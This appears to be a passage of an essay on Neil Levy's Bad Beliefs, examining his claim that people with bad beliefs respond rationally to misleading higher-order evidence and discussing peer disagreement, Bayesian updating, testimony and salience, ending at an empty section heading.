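# Neil Levy's argument that human belief formation is a rational response to higher-order evidence

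## The thesis and the picture of human reasoning it rejects

In *Bad Beliefs*, Neil Levy (2022) argues that people who reject the expert consensus on human-caused climate change, evolution, or the safety and effectiveness of vaccines mostly reason as well as those who accept it. He rejects the usual explanations, which attribute these beliefs to ignorance or poor reasoning. On his account, such people respond sensibly to their evidence, but that evidence is misleading. Much of it is higher-order evidence, which in his usage covers evidence about how reliable the direct evidence is and about how other people respond to it.

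Many Americans doubt evolution or climate change, though scientists agree on the outlines of both. In a 2014 Gallup poll, about half of Americans rejected the theory of evolution. A 2019 survey found that 66 percent of Democrats and 27 percent of Republicans supported policies to limit global warming. Levy attributes the Republicans' reluctance to doubt about whether there is a problem, since only a minority of them report believing that climate change is a serious threat. The public has no easy way to test these theories for itself.

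### What makes a belief bad

Levy counts a belief as bad when it conflicts with what the relevant authorities believe and the believer holds it even though the public can easily find either the evidence for a more accurate view or the fact that the authorities disagree. The relevant authorities are the people and institutions that the public widely regards as best placed to answer the question, such as scientists on evolution and historians on the Holocaust.

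Levy judges whether a belief is bad by comparing it with what the authorities think. A bad belief can therefore be true, if the evidence as a whole happens to mislead, and a false belief need not be bad. Levy is an atheist, but he does not class theists as bad believers, because he thinks a thoughtful person who knows the arguments can reasonably conclude that God exists. He also distinguishes bad beliefs from beliefs that the believer's own evidence does not support. He imagines a detective who decides out of prejudice that a suspect is guilty, while a forensic report she has not yet read supports the same conclusion. The total evidence supports her belief but her own evidence does not, and Levy sets that sort of fault aside. He wants to find out whether people who hold bad beliefs have good grounds of their own, so his definition leaves that question open.

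The University of Oxford's page for *Bad Beliefs* and the book's back flap describe bad beliefs more loosely, as those that "blatantly conflict with easily available evidence". Alex Worsnip, who reviewed the book for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, objects that this comes close to making Levy's thesis false by definition, because it is hard to see how a belief that flouts easily available evidence could be a proper response to evidence. Worsnip considers a repair, on which the contrary evidence exists but the believer does not have it. Levy cannot accept this repair, since he denies that climate sceptics are generally worse informed than other people.

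The wording in the book's preface is better because it requires conflict with the authorities, and a believer can disagree with them while having a good deal of evidence on her side. Levy holds that bad beliefs conflict with the direct evidence but fit the higher-order evidence. Whether this removes the tension depends on how much weight the higher-order evidence should get when the two conflict, and Levy needs to give an argument for that.

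People may also report beliefs they don't really hold. Levy describes a 2018 study in which the political scientists Schaffner and Luks showed people unlabelled photographs of the crowds at the Trump and Obama inaugurations, just after the Trump administration had claimed a record attendance. Fifteen percent of Trump voters picked the plainly smaller Trump crowd as the larger, compared with two or three percent of Clinton voters and non-voters. Levy thinks most of these Trump voters were showing support for their side, and he concedes that polls therefore exaggerate how many people hold strange beliefs. But parents who say they distrust vaccines vaccinate their children less often, and it is hard to believe they would put their own children at risk just to show support for a side. He concludes that the beliefs with the worst consequences are mostly sincere.

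### Heuristics, biases and two types of thinking

The picture of human reasoning that Levy opposes comes largely from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who studied heuristics (mental shortcuts) and biases (lopsided habits of weighing information). According to this approach, both made sense in the environment in which humans evolved but can lead people astray in the modern one. For example, the salience bias leads people to give vivid or emotionally charged information more weight than dull information, so a terrorist attack affects their decisions more than the heart attacks and strokes that urban pollution causes. As Levy describes this view, they may then give up civil liberties for a tiny gain in safety while ignoring a much likelier danger that is easier to reduce.

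Dual process theory offers a mechanism for this. Its proponents divide thinking into two types. Type 1 thinking is fast, effortless, involuntary and usually unconscious. Type 2 thinking is slow, deliberate and effortful, and it gets worse when the thinker has too much else on her mind. People need it for mathematics, science and philosophy. Because they can do only so much of it, Type 1 thinking settles most questions by default. Even careful deliberation starts from material that Type 1 thinking has already sorted. If the rational answer to a problem is the one a person would reach after careful deliberation, people will often miss it.

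Bad beliefs seem to fit this picture well. Someone who values free markets may find climate change threatening because an adequate response would probably involve regulation. She therefore examines the evidence for it harshly and accepts contrary evidence with little scrutiny. Researchers explain belief in conspiracy theories in a similar way, but name more biases. In *Believing badly ain't so bad*, a review of Levy's book, Sullivan-Bissett (2022) mentions an intentionality bias (a preference for explanations in which someone meant the event to happen), a proportionality bias (the expectation that big events have big causes) and a causality bias (a readiness to see causal links between things that merely occur together).

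Few defenders of this picture think that people would be better off without their shortcuts. People have little time and the world is complicated, so a process that is right most of the time may be the best available. Levy notes that the psychologist Keith Stanovich, a leading dual process theorist, has long resisted equating Type 1 thinking with irrationality. Levy rejects the common assumption that people who respond to a label, a default or the opinion of their neighbours are responding to something other than evidence.

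He traces that assumption to a faulty inference, which he compares to the nativist argument that infants receive too little instruction to learn everything they come to know, so genes must supply the rest. The psychologist Cecilia Heyes replies that infants have ample opportunities to learn. Levy says experimenters make a similar mistake when they see that participants had little direct evidence for a judgment and infer that evidence did not produce it, because they overlook the higher-order evidence the participants also had.

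### Three deficit accounts

Explanations of bad belief usually name something the believer lacks, and Levy sorts them by what that is. According to information deficit accounts, people go wrong because they have received bad information or none, through failing schools, partisan television, echo chambers or the campaigns of fossil fuel companies, and the remedy is to spread the truth more widely. Levy accepts this explanation for many everyday errors, such as the idea that people use only a tenth of their brains. It does not explain climate change denial well. The best single predictor of denial is being on the political right, especially the pro-market right, and sceptics on the whole know about as much climate science as other people. They do underestimate how much scientists agree, so the information deficit account is partly right, but the information they lack is itself higher-order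 evidence, which is where Levy recommends looking for an explanation.

According to rationality deficit accounts, believers have good enough information but handle it badly. They may rely on the shortcuts that Kahneman and Tversky described, or engage in motivated reasoning, which is steered by a wish to reach a certain conclusion. In an influential version developed by the legal scholar Dan Kahan, people reason so as to protect the identity of their group. A simple lack of ability cannot be the cause, because among American Republicans greater scientific literacy goes with more scepticism about climate change. Defenders of the account therefore ask how able people use their ability.

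Virtue deficit accounts hold that people form bad beliefs because they lack intellectual virtues such as open-mindedness and humility, or have vices such as dogmatism, and that the remedy is to cultivate better habits of mind. Levy examines a dispute between the philosophers Saul Kripke and Quassim Cassam. Kripke once read part of a defence of astrology, could not refute its specific claims, and dismissed it anyway. Cassam considers this dogmatic. He thinks that a person who refuses to engage with an argument loses the right to be confident that it is wrong, and so no longer knows that it is wrong. He also thinks that the more dubious a view is, the easier it is to refute.

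Levy thinks the disagreement depends on a matter of fact, and he agrees with Kripke about it. In his view, a layperson who tries to rebut a technical argument alone is more likely to lose what she knows than one who dismisses it and leaves the rebuttal to specialists. He uses himself as an example. He has followed climate science for more than a decade, but when he comes across a sophisticated denial of it, he often knows that it is wrong and has no idea why.

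Each of the three deficits may explain some cases, but Levy thinks that even together they fall well short of a full explanation. His objections do not yet show that bad believers are rational, because a well-informed and clever person can use her knowledge and intelligence to defend what she would like to be true. To show that they are rational, he needs an account of what bad believers are doing right.

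### The tampered map

Levy claims that bad beliefs, in central cases, come from "genuinely and wholly rational processes". He gives the example of a visitor to a foreign city who gets lost because pranksters have altered the map he picked up at the tourist office. The visitor read the map correctly and had no grounds to suspect it, so the error came from the map rather than his reasoning. On Levy's view, someone who rejects vaccines is in a similar position. Her epistemic environment (the people, institutions, messages and signals from which she forms her beliefs) contains false leads, some of which other people have planted. Tobacco companies set out to manufacture doubt about the link between smoking and cancer, and fossil fuel interests later copied their methods.

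Levy adds that people who accept vaccines reason in much the same way as people who refuse them. Both groups defer to others, believing something because a person, group or institution they trust believes it, but only those who accept vaccines defer to reliable sources.

The comparison works only if, as Levy stipulates, the visitor has no grounds to suspect tampering. Many climate sceptics know that large numbers of people accept the science, as Worsnip points out in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. They look more like a visitor with two maps that disagree. To keep the analogy, Levy has to show that they have good reason to follow the map they do.

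He makes his case over the length of the book. Laid out in steps, and with some help from Worsnip's reconstruction, the argument is this:

1. The direct evidence on a question such as climate change is too extensive and too technical for any one person to assess, and this holds for scientists as well.
2. People therefore have to rely on others for much of what they believe, and they do so constantly, often without noticing.
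3. What other people believe, recommend or take for granted is genuine evidence, of the higher-order kind.
4. This evidence reaches people through many cues, among them the views of their community and party, marks of expertise, repetition, and the way someone frames a set of options or chooses a default.
5. People respond to these cues as evidence and give them roughly the weight they deserve, for instance by placing more trust in those who seem competent and well disposed towards them.
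6. Anyone who responds to evidence in this way is reasoning well, even if the evidence misleads her.
7. People who reject climate science, evolution or vaccines typically arrive at their view in this way, in an environment full of misleading signals.
8. Their beliefs are therefore typically the product of rational processes, and improving the environment promises more than trying to improve the reasoners.

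Worsnip accepts that individuals depend on others, which he calls a truism in current epistemology. But he does not see why agreement among people like oneself should count for more than agreement among outsiders, as steps 5 and 7 of Levy's argument both require. Sullivan-Bissett is more sympathetic and thinks the thesis is probably right "in spirit if not necessarily in all of the details".

### Direct and ecological rationality

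Levy claims that people reason well in the sense that their reasoning is directly rational. A process is directly rational if it responds to evidence as evidence and gives it suitable weight. This is more demanding than ecological rationality, which requires only that a process tends to give right answers in its environment, however it gets them. A standard example of an ecologically rational process is the recognition heuristic. Asked which of two foreign cities is larger, people guess the one they have heard of, and in some domains this kind of guess is usually correct.

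Levy uses an invented case to distinguish ecological rationality from responding to reasons. Suppose a benevolent God made throwing dice a reliable way to choose investments. An investor who relied on the dice would be ecologically rational, since the method works, even though the way a die falls is no reason to prefer one investment to another.

Levy wants the stronger status for several reasons. Ecological rationality is too easy to achieve, since any method that happens to work qualifies. Claiming only that much would also leave him with little to dispute, because many psychologists already grant that mental shortcuts work well overall; on their view, as he puts it, people are "rationally irrational". Nor would it help him defend the people he most wants to defend. A way of forming beliefs that leads someone to reject vaccines is not giving her right answers on that subject in her environment.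 If she is rational, it must be because she responded properly to the evidence she had, as the visitor did with the altered map.

The boundary between the two is not sharp. Levy contrasts a recommendation, which is evidence that an option is good, with the bands on a snake, which might merely correlate with venom. Yet a hiker who knows about the correlation can use the bands as evidence. Levy also allows that the recognition heuristic may turn out to be directly rational, because having heard of a city may be evidence of its size. So the distinction depends less on the cue than on how a person uses it, especially whether she discounts it when she learns that it is unreliable or has something better to go on. Levy thinks people typically do discount cues in this way. For example, they give a friend's restaurant tip less weight if the restaurant has just failed a health inspection. Experiments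 in which people followed a cue regardless of such information would count against his view.

Levy does not claim that rational people always reach the truth, or that every mental process is directly rational. He allows that some nudges, which shift people's choices by changing how options are presented without forbidding any, may be merely ecologically rational. He is unsure what to say about priming, in which exposure to a word or image slightly alters later behaviour. He does not dismiss direct evidence either, since deferring to scientists makes sense largely because they have worked through it. He also warns that much of his material comes from social and political psychology, where researchers have often failed to reproduce published results, and he expects some of the studies he cites to prove flawed.

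Levy also admits a tension between his advice and his method. He recommends deference, yet he argues, as an individual, against a view that he thinks is nearly universal among the people best placed to judge. He replies that he relies throughout on the work of others in psychology, cultural evolution and social epistemology, but he grants that this eases the tension without resolving it.

### How Levy came to the view

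Levy says in his acknowledgements that he began the book by explaining bad beliefs as failures of rationality, but changed his mind during the Covid lockdowns, first in Britain and then in Australia. He had earlier endorsed the view that people are not rational enough to live up to the ideal of thinking for themselves, and that paternalistic measures must make up the difference.

Levy had already reached part of the new view in *Due deference to denialism* (2017, in print 2019). There he rejected ignorance and irrationality as the main explanations of climate scepticism and traced the difference between the two sides to whom they defer to. He even suggested that a sceptic's lopsided treatment of the evidence might be individually rational. But he still wrote of the "weaknesses of human reasoning" and looked for their compensating benefits. One of his examples was the Wason selection task,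 in which participants must say which of four cards they need to turn over to check whether a rule holds. About 10 percent of people choose correctly when working alone, compared with about 70 percent when groups talk the problem through. Levy concluded that habits which look like defects in a lone reasoner, such as attacking unwelcome arguments harder than welcome ones, may be adaptations for arguing in groups.

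In the book, Levy still thinks that people reason badly when they are cut off from others. But he now holds that people who take their views from those they trust are weighing evidence, and usually weighing it well. He previously treated this reliance on social cues as a way of coping with a limited ability to reason.

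## First-order and higher-order evidence

Levy's defence of people with bad beliefs depends on treating other people's opinions, recommendations and credentials as evidence, which he classes as higher-order. Epistemologists already used that term, mostly in a narrower sense, for signs that a person may have reasoned badly. They still disagree about whether such signs should change what the person believes. If Levy's cues are the same sort of evidence, that disagreement extends to his argument. If not, he needs another account of why people do well to heed them.

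### Clues and the person who reads them

First-order evidence bears directly on whether a claim is true. In Levy's examples, the pattern of blood in a room is evidence that the killer used a knife, and fingerprints on a light switch are evidence that the killer was the butler. Higher-order evidence bears on that evidence or on the person assessing it. Whiting's *Recent Work on Higher-Order Evidence* gives the example of a detective. A trail of blood under a door indicates that there is a clue in the ballroom. The detective's assistant says that the evidence points to the butler, and an epistemologist adds that such evidence requires the detective to believe the butler guilty, rather than merely permitting it. The detective also knows that the butler is a friend, which inclines her to think him innocent. Respectively, these facts concern what evidence there is, which way it points, what it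 requires her to believe, and how well she can judge it.

One remark can be both first-order and higher-order evidence. The assistant probably would not have said that the evidence points to the butler unless he thought the butler did it, so his remark is also indirect testimony about the murder.

The most discussed example in the recent literature is Hypoxia, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence* describes in detail. Aisha is flying a small, unpressurised plane and wonders whether she has enough fuel to reach Hawaii. She knows that her gauges and maps support one answer or the other to a degree of about 0.99. She calculates that she has enough fuel, and the readings do support this conclusion. Then she checks her altitude and sees that she is at risk of hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen that impairs reasoning but leaves the sufferer feeling clear-headed. She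 knows that pilots at this altitude get such calculations right only half the time.

It would be reckless for Aisha to head out over the Pacific, and many epistemologists conclude that she should lose confidence that she has enough fuel. Yet her altitude has no bearing on how much fuel is in the tank, and the unchanged gauge readings still support her conclusion. Her evidence therefore seems to support a belief that she would be unreasonable to keep.

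If Aisha stays confident while taking the risk of hypoxia seriously, she shows epistemic akrasia, which means holding a belief while judging that it is probably irrational or that one's evidence does not support it. The name comes from ethics, where akrasia is acting against one's better judgment. Whiting illustrates how strange the epistemic version is with a detective who believes that the butler is innocent and also believes that she is irrational to think so. She would decide to release him and then advise her colleagues to stop her.

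Hypoxia differs from ordinary cases of learning that appearances are deceptive. Suppose a wall looks red and you find out that a red lamp is shining on it. You can still say that the wall's look was a good reason to call it red, and that you responded sensibly until you learned of the lamp. Aisha can say neither, because she now doubts whether the readings ever supported her conclusion. Her doubt is also specific to her, since someone on the ground who looked at the same readings and knew her altitude would have no reason to lose confidence. And she seems obliged to set aside the readings even though she still has them. If she could go on using them, she could argue that her calculation was correct and that she must therefore be immune to hypoxia, which would be absurd.

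### Restaurant Check

Disagreement can also be a sign that one has made a mistake. In Restaurant Check, a case that the philosopher David Christensen published in 2007, five friends agree to add a 20 percent tip to the bill and split the total evenly. One works out in her head that each person owes $43, and another gets $45. Both have seen the same bill and are equally good at arithmetic. Epistemologists call such people epistemic peers, and Matheson explains in *Disagreement and Higher-Order Evidence* that peers are equally likely to be right.

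Some made-up numbers show what the disagreement is worth. Call the two diners Ana and Ben. Suppose each gets a sum like this right 80 percent of the time, that one's mistakes do not make the other's more likely, and that when both are wrong they never hit on the same wrong answer. Before they compare answers, the possibilities are these:

| Outcome | Probability | Do their answers match? |
|---|---|---|
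| Both right | 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 | Yes |
| Ana right, Ben wrong | 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 | No |
| Ana wrong, Ben right | 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 | No |
| Both wrong | 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 | No |

The probability that their answers differ is 0.36, and the probability that they differ and Ana is right is 0.16. Once she hears that Ben's answer is different, the probability that hers is correct falls from 0.8 to 0.16/0.36, or about 0.44. Ben's answer is equally likely to be correct, and the probability that both are wrong is about 0.11. Ana's answer is now more likely to be wrong than right, although she has not found a mistake in her working.

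Agreement, by contrast, should raise Ana's confidence. If wrong answers never match, two matching answers must both be right. Even if the two people gave the same wrong answer in one out of ten cases where both were wrong, agreement would raise Ana's confidence to 0.64/0.644, or about 0.99. Levy makes the same point without the arithmetic, and adds that the number of people who agree also matters, provided they are to some degree independent of one another.

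Most philosophers accept that Ana should conciliate, which means moving some way towards Ben's view or at least losing confidence in her own. But people disagree about almost everything, so conciliating could leave nobody entitled to much confidence, a worry known as the problem of spinelessness. Many epistemologists respond by counting people as peers only if they have exactly the same evidence and abilities, which means that few people have peers. The philosopher Jennifer Lackey objects that this definition excludes the real disagreements that made the debate interesting.

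Levy argues that dissent counts even when it comes from someone slightly less reliable, and the arithmetic supports this. If Ben is right only 75 percent of the time, Ana's confidence should still fall to 0.5, and if he is right half the time, it should fall to about 0.67. Levy allows that she may dismiss Ben if the sum is trivially easy or he is incompetent, and that a climate scientist need not be moved by the millions of laypeople who think she is wrong. The arithmetic supports these exceptions too. If someone who is right 999 times in 1,000 hears a contrary answer from someone who is right half the time, her confidence should drop only to about 0.998.

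The same reasoning poses a problem for climate sceptics. A layperson who disagrees with people much more reliable than she is should mostly defer to them. Sceptics usually know that many scientists disagree with them, so whether they are reasonable depends on how reliable their evidence suggests those scientists are.

### Whether higher-order evidence should change belief

Philosophers who want Aisha to lose confidence usually say that she must set aside her calculation and ask how likely she was to get it right, given everything else she knows. Adam Elga's Equal Weight View applies this to disagreement. A person who learns that an adviser disagrees with her should be as confident that she is right as she would have been if she had been told the circumstances before thinking the question through. Ana's 0.44 comes from applying this rule.

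Thomas Kelly objects that this makes rationality too easy. Someone could botch the first-order reasoning completely, adjust to a peer's view and count as fully rational, because she must now ignore the evidence she mishandled. Christensen replies that a person who got every step right is still more rational than one who made up for an early mistake. In *Peer Disagreement and Higher-Order Evidence* (2010), Kelly proposes that a person should believe whatever her total evidence supports, which includes a peer's opinion. On this view, if the bill clearly supports one answer, Ana and Ben might have to adjust by different amounts.

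Another objection is that conciliation undermines itself. Philosophers who seem to be peers disagree about conciliation, so a conciliationist should apparently lose confidence in it. Elga answers that a basic method for forming beliefs has to exempt itself. Christensen thinks conciliation can be correct and binding even on someone who has good reason to doubt it, which means accepting that akrasia is sometimes rational.

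On steadfast views, Aisha may keep her belief and dismiss the warning. These views avoid akrasia but seem dogmatic, particularly if she has a plane full of passengers. Level-splitters, among them Maria Lasonen-Aarnio, think Aisha should respond to each body of evidence separately. She should believe that she has enough fuel, because the readings support it, and also believe that her readings probably do not support it, because of the altitude. This view makes akrasia rational, which has odd results. If Aisha took many such flights, she could check each calculation against her own belief about the fuel, find that she had been right every time, and conclude that hypoxia never affected her. Christensen thinks Aisha faces a dilemma in which she breaks some requirement of rationality whatever she believes.

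According to *More Hope for Conciliationism*, whether higher-order evidence should affect first-order beliefs at all is still an open question, separate from the debate about peers. If it should, the paper holds, conciliation probably follows.

*Instrumentalism and Higher Order Defeat* explains why the usual verdict on Hypoxia is hard to reconcile with the Bayesian rule for revising probabilities as evidence comes in. In the paper's version, a pilot starts with a probability of 0.5 that she can reach Los Angeles. She reads the dials and rightly becomes confident that she can. Then ground control tells her that she has been hypoxic and that hypoxic pilots do no better than chance at this kind of judgment. On the usual verdict, she should return to 0.5. But before take-off she would have said that, given those dial readings, the state of her brain makes no difference to whether there is enough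 fuel. If she follows the Bayesian rule, she has to stand by that judgment and stay confident. The paper tentatively solves this by denying that the pilot is uncertain about what rationality requires, but the case then loses what made it higher-order.

### Tal's argument that such evidence is idle

In *Is Higher-Order Evidence Evidence?*, Tal defends the steadfast side with a dilemma. Suppose a brilliant colleague tells you that one of your beliefs is irrational. If you made no mistake, the remark is misleading. If you did make one, your original evidence already required you to correct it, so the remark is superfluous. You do not know which case you are in, but you know it must be one of the two. The remark could therefore change what you ought to believe only by misleading you, so you should not revise your belief because of it.

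Tal compares this to a traveller who is morally obliged to do her best to reach Rome. She has directions she knows are accurate and easy to follow. Someone offers her another set, which will either get her there faster or lead her to a random destination. She ought to keep the directions she has. Tal thinks a person's original evidence is like the first set of directions, because it is a perfectly accurate guide to what she ought to believe.

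Tal admits that the analogy is imperfect, because the traveller can easily follow her directions, whereas people often cannot tell what their evidence supports. He grants that higher-order evidence is often a better guide to this than their own judgment. But he classes heeding it as prudent, like getting a good night's sleep before thinking hard, and says that rationality does not require everything that would help a person to be rational. He imagines Watson, who assesses evidence so badly that he does slightly better by following hunches. Tal thinks it would still be irrational for Watson to believe something on a hunch.

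This seems to leave people who follow Tal's advice akratic, since they would keep a belief despite good testimony that it is irrational. Tal replies that if akrasia is always irrational, then anyone whose evidence supports an attitude must also have enough justification to believe that the attitude is rational, and that misleading testimony should not displace that justification either.

The argument works only on a demanding standard of rationality, on which people ought to believe what their evidence supports whether or not they can tell what that is. By this standard, Aisha is rational to believe that she has enough fuel, although she would be foolish to act on that belief. Levy wants to know whether people who form bad beliefs are open to criticism for how they reason, and what Tal calls prudence seems at least as relevant to that question as rationality in this demanding sense.

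Even on Tal's standard, his objection does not apply to most of Levy's cases. Tal explicitly excludes cases in which the other person has more evidence, because that person's opinion then provides ordinary evidence about the subject. The excluded cases include laypeople listening to doctors, scientists or better-informed friends. Tal's dilemma also requires some original evidence for the new information to repeat or contradict. A diner who knows nothing about a restaurant has none, so a friend's tip can be neither superfluous nor misleading about what her evidence already supported.

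Tal's argument might apply to a sceptic who has seen temperature records that support global warming and then hears from a commentator she trusts that the records do not support it. If the commentator has seen only the same records, Tal would say she should ignore him. But commentators who reject climate science usually claim to know more than that, for example that someone tampered with the data. Such claims are ordinary testimony, and Tal's argument gives her no reason to disregard them.

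### Levy's wider concept

In the preface to *Bad Beliefs*, Levy counts evidence about how other people respond to the first-order evidence as higher-order evidence. In a later chapter he introduces the concept more conventionally, as evidence about one's evidence, but he soon adds that a recommendation may lead someone to choose an option she has no first-order evidence about. He says such a recommendation is evidence about what the evidence supports when someone understands it properly, rather than evidence about *her* evidence.

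This lets him count many things as higher-order evidence. Qualifications, publications and prizes are higher-order evidence for an expert's opinion, and a consensus among experts is higher-order evidence too. Prestige also counts, because a person's success is a sign that she acts or thinks well. For Levy, peer review also supplies higher-order evidence, since a paper that has passed it is somewhat more likely to be reliable. He includes salience because people often make things prominent to recommend them or warn against them. He also says that giving a speaker a platform is evidence for the speaker's views. In a short summary of the book, Levy describes a voter who knows nothing about the candidates or their policies. She learns that a well-informed and compassionate friend is voting for the Green candidate, and this may be enough for her to do the same.

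Dutilh Novaes (2023), in *The (higher-order) evidential significance of attention and trust*, points out that Levy's cases are far from the ones epistemologists usually discuss. In the usual cases, such as Aisha's, two bodies of evidence conflict and the question is which should prevail. Levy mostly writes about people who lack first-order evidence or cannot interpret it, and who rely on others instead. Their evidence need not conflict, and the voter has no reasoning of her own to doubt. Dutilh Novaes concludes that much of the existing literature is of little help with Levy's questions, but she accepts his concept of higher-order evidence as "perfectly adequate". Epistemologists have never settled on a definition, and if disagreement counts as higher-order evidence, she sees no reason why agreement should not.

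In *Response to Commentators*, Levy thinks that this defence covers only part of his usage. Agreement may show that someone has handled her evidence well or has not missed any, but people often receive testimony on subjects about which they have no other evidence. He concedes that "higher" is a relational term, which gives some reason not to use it when there is no lower-order evidence for the testimony to be about. But he replies that there is always the other person's evidence. When he recommends a restaurant, for example, he gives his listener evidence that his own evidence supports thinking it good.

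Epistemologists who use the term more strictly also disagree about what it covers. Dorst (2020), in *Higher-Order Evidence*, reports that it has had at least two different uses. Chen and Worsnip, in *Disagreement and Higher-Order Evidence*, show how hard it is to define. Defining it as any evidence about what a person's evidence supports is too broad, because a poll with the Democrats well ahead is evidence both that they will win and that one's evidence supports expecting them to win. Requiring that it have no bearing on the first-order question would exclude standard examples. If Sherlock Holmes tells you that the clues you have both seen point to the priest, that is usually counted as higher-order evidence, but it also makes it more likely that the priest did it.

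Chen and Worsnip themselves define higher-order evidence about a claim as anything that bears on the claim through what it indicates about whether the evidence supports the claim or whether believing it is rational. Holmes's remark fits because it makes the priest's guilt more likely only by showing that the clues point to him. The definition also covers the case of someone who expects the Democrats to win and then learns that she is prone to wishful thinking about politics. Her habit gives her reason to doubt her forecast, even though it is not evidence about the election.

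They do not think that ordinary testimony meets this definition. A reliable instrument's reading is first-order evidence for what it indicates, and they see no reason to treat a reliable person differently. They acknowledge that others, including Richard Feldman, seem to treat testimony as a sign that the speaker has evidence, which is close to Levy's view of the restaurant tip. A friend's tip would lose its value if she turned out to have no grounds for it, but that doesn't settle the matter in Levy's favour. A thermometer reading also loses its value if the thermometer turns out to be broken, and nobody concludes from this that thermometers have evidence.

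### Whether evidence of evidence is evidence

If a friend's recommendation shows only that she has evidence that a restaurant is good, Levy's reply also requires that her having that evidence makes it more likely that the restaurant is good. Feldman's slogan for the general idea is "evidence of evidence is evidence". Tal and Comesaña's *Is Evidence of Evidence Evidence?* begins with examples much like Levy's. In one, a news report says that researchers have found strong evidence linking cancer to frequent mobile phone use. Readers do not know what the evidence is, but other things being equal they should become more confident that there is a link.

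As a universal principle, however, the slogan fails on its simplest readings. Branden Fitelson's counterexample uses playing cards. Someone draws a card from a full pack and shows it to John, and you learn only that it is black. This makes it more likely that John has seen the ace of spades, which would be conclusive evidence that the card is an ace. But the card is no more likely to be an ace, since 2 of the 26 black cards are aces, the same proportion as 4 in the full pack of 52. William Roche altered the case so that John sees the card only if it is the ace of spades. Learning that the card is black then doubles the chance that John has conclusive evidence of an ace, from 1 in 52 to 1 in 26, but the chance of an ace still does not change.

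Tal and Comesaña respond that it matters whether the evidence exists, not who has it. In both card cases, learning the colour makes it no more likely that there *is* conclusive evidence of an ace. They then find a counterexample to their own version. Suppose you learn that there is evidence that it rained here a million years ago, but also that this evidence is misleading because it did not rain. They therefore add that the new information must not defeat, or cancel, the support the evidence would otherwise give.

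Moretti (2016), in *Tal and Comesaña on evidence of evidence*, argues that the repaired principle is also false, and Roche defends a condition of his own. McCutcheon, in *On a No Defeat Evidence Principle of Tal and Comesaña*, thinks that Moretti's and Roche's objections fail, but offers a new one that he thinks succeeds.

Levy needs only the claim that a recommendation from a well-placed person normally, though not always, makes an option more likely to be good. None of the card examples undermines this claim, and Levy agrees that other information can cancel a recommendation's effect.

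The distinction between evidence that exists and evidence that someone holds matters for explaining bad beliefs. Suppose you learn that an industry has begun paying researchers to look for evidence against global warming. It becomes more likely that somebody has such evidence, but no more likely that warming is not happening. Someone who hears that some scientists have found contrary evidence, but doesn't know about the funding, may reasonably take it more seriously than it deserves. Levy thinks this happens to people in a polluted epistemic environment.

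### If the cues are only testimony

If Chen and Worsnip are right that most of Levy's cues are ordinary first-order testimony, his position improves in one respect. Steadfast philosophers and level-splitters doubt that evidence about a person's own reasoning should change her belief about the world, but this gives them no reason to doubt that testimony should. Chen and Worsnip similarly argue that a dissenter's opinion counts as testimony even if she is not a peer, and even if two people can rationally draw different conclusions from the same evidence. Ana can lower her confidence to 0.44 without deciding that she reasoned badly if she treats her own answer and Ben's as readings from two equally reliable instruments.

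Testimony also fits easily into the Bayesian framework that has trouble with Hypoxia. *Instrumentalism and Higher Order Defeat* gives a formula for an instrument that either affirms or denies a claim and is equally reliable in both cases. Let p be the probability of the claim beforehand, and r the chance that the instrument reads correctly. After it affirms the claim, the probability should be

p × r / (p × r + (1 − p) × (1 − r)).

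If r is 0.5, the answer is p, so the reading makes no difference. The same formula applies to what people say. If someone thinks a claim is 30 percent likely and hears it from a source that is right 80 percent of the time, the probability rises to about 63 percent. If she believes the source is wrong more often than right, its endorsement should make her less confident. Two people can therefore hear the same statement from the same scientists and reasonably move in opposite directions because they disagree about how reliable scientists are. This is close to the conclusion Levy wants, and reaching it does not require calling any of the evidence higher-order.

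Levy would lose the suggestion that psychologists overlooked a special kind of evidence. His complaint would become that they gave participants testimony without noticing, for instance by making one option the default. Almost everyone agrees that testimony is evidence, so the dispute would be about whether such cues convey recommendations and whether people treat them that way. His case for nudges already takes this form.

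Levy would also have to restate his claim that bad beliefs conflict with the first-order evidence but fit the higher-order evidence. If testimony is first-order evidence, the sceptic's trusted sources have to outweigh both her direct evidence and the testimony of scientists, and no general rule gives the opinions of others priority. Worsnip's objection that sceptics know about the contrary consensus would be just as strong.

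Higher-order evidence in the strict sense would still play some role. Most people have good reason to think that they cannot assess climate data, and this is evidence about their own abilities, like Aisha's altitude. It explains why a layperson should put little weight on her own reading of a graph. But it only gives her a reason to suspend judgment, whichever way she was leaning, so any positive view she holds has to come from the people she trusts.

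Dutilh Novaes suggests in a footnote that marks of a speaker's competence, such as credentials, may be higher-order evidence even if what the speaker says is not. A doctorate in climate science indicates how much weight its holder's word on the subject deserves, but is not itself evidence that the planet is warming. It therefore belongs with Whiting's examples of evidence about the strength of one's evidence, and in the formula it affects r.

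### Attention and salience

Levy most needs a separate argument for salience as a cue, because something can be salient without anyone having said anything. Dutilh Novaes approaches salience through a model of how people exchange information, in which a person first notices a source, then decides whether it is worth engaging with, and only then considers what it says. Evidence that nobody notices has no effect, so the way a society directs attention shapes what its members believe. Drawing on the philosopher Jessie Munton, Dutilh Novaes gives the example of news media that constantly report crimes by immigrants when such crimes are rare. Each report may be accurate, but audiences come to believe that immigrants are especially prone to crime.

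She agrees with Levy that prominence is a sign of relevance. If many people in a community are attending to something, that is some reason for a member to attend to it too, if only to coordinate with the others. But Levy's account of bad beliefs requires prominence to be evidence of *truth*, and she does not think it is rational to treat it that way in general. A claim does gain support when many independent sources repeat it. In a closely connected community, however, people often repeat what they heard from one another, so a claim may become prominent without gaining any support. Propagandists can also create prominence deliberately, by suppressing contrary messages or flooding people with noise.

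Levy concedes much of this. He says he should have discussed attention and the harm it can do, and that people may make something prominent to criticise it as well as to recommend it. He describes salience as higher-order evidence that something is important, which is weaker than evidence that it is true. A newspaper that puts a suspected vaccine injury on its front page gives readers a reason to think the story matters. It gives them a reason to think such injuries are common only if they have grounds to believe its editors choose typical cases, but editors often choose a story because it is unusual.

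## Learning from the community

Levy argues that people must take most of their beliefs from others, because much of what they need to know is too hard for anyone to discover alone. His first example is Sir John Franklin's expedition, whose two ships became stuck in the ice of the Canadian Arctic in 1846. The entire crew died in a region that the local Inuit considered rich in resources. The crew had training and ample supplies, but they could not make caribou-skin clothing, build snow houses or light fires without wood. The Inuit could not easily have rediscovered these skills either. An epidemic in the 1820s seems to have killed many older members of one group, the Polar Inuit, and the survivors no longer knew how to design kayaks and snow houses. They recovered these skills only around 1862, when they learned them from another group.

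### Nardoo

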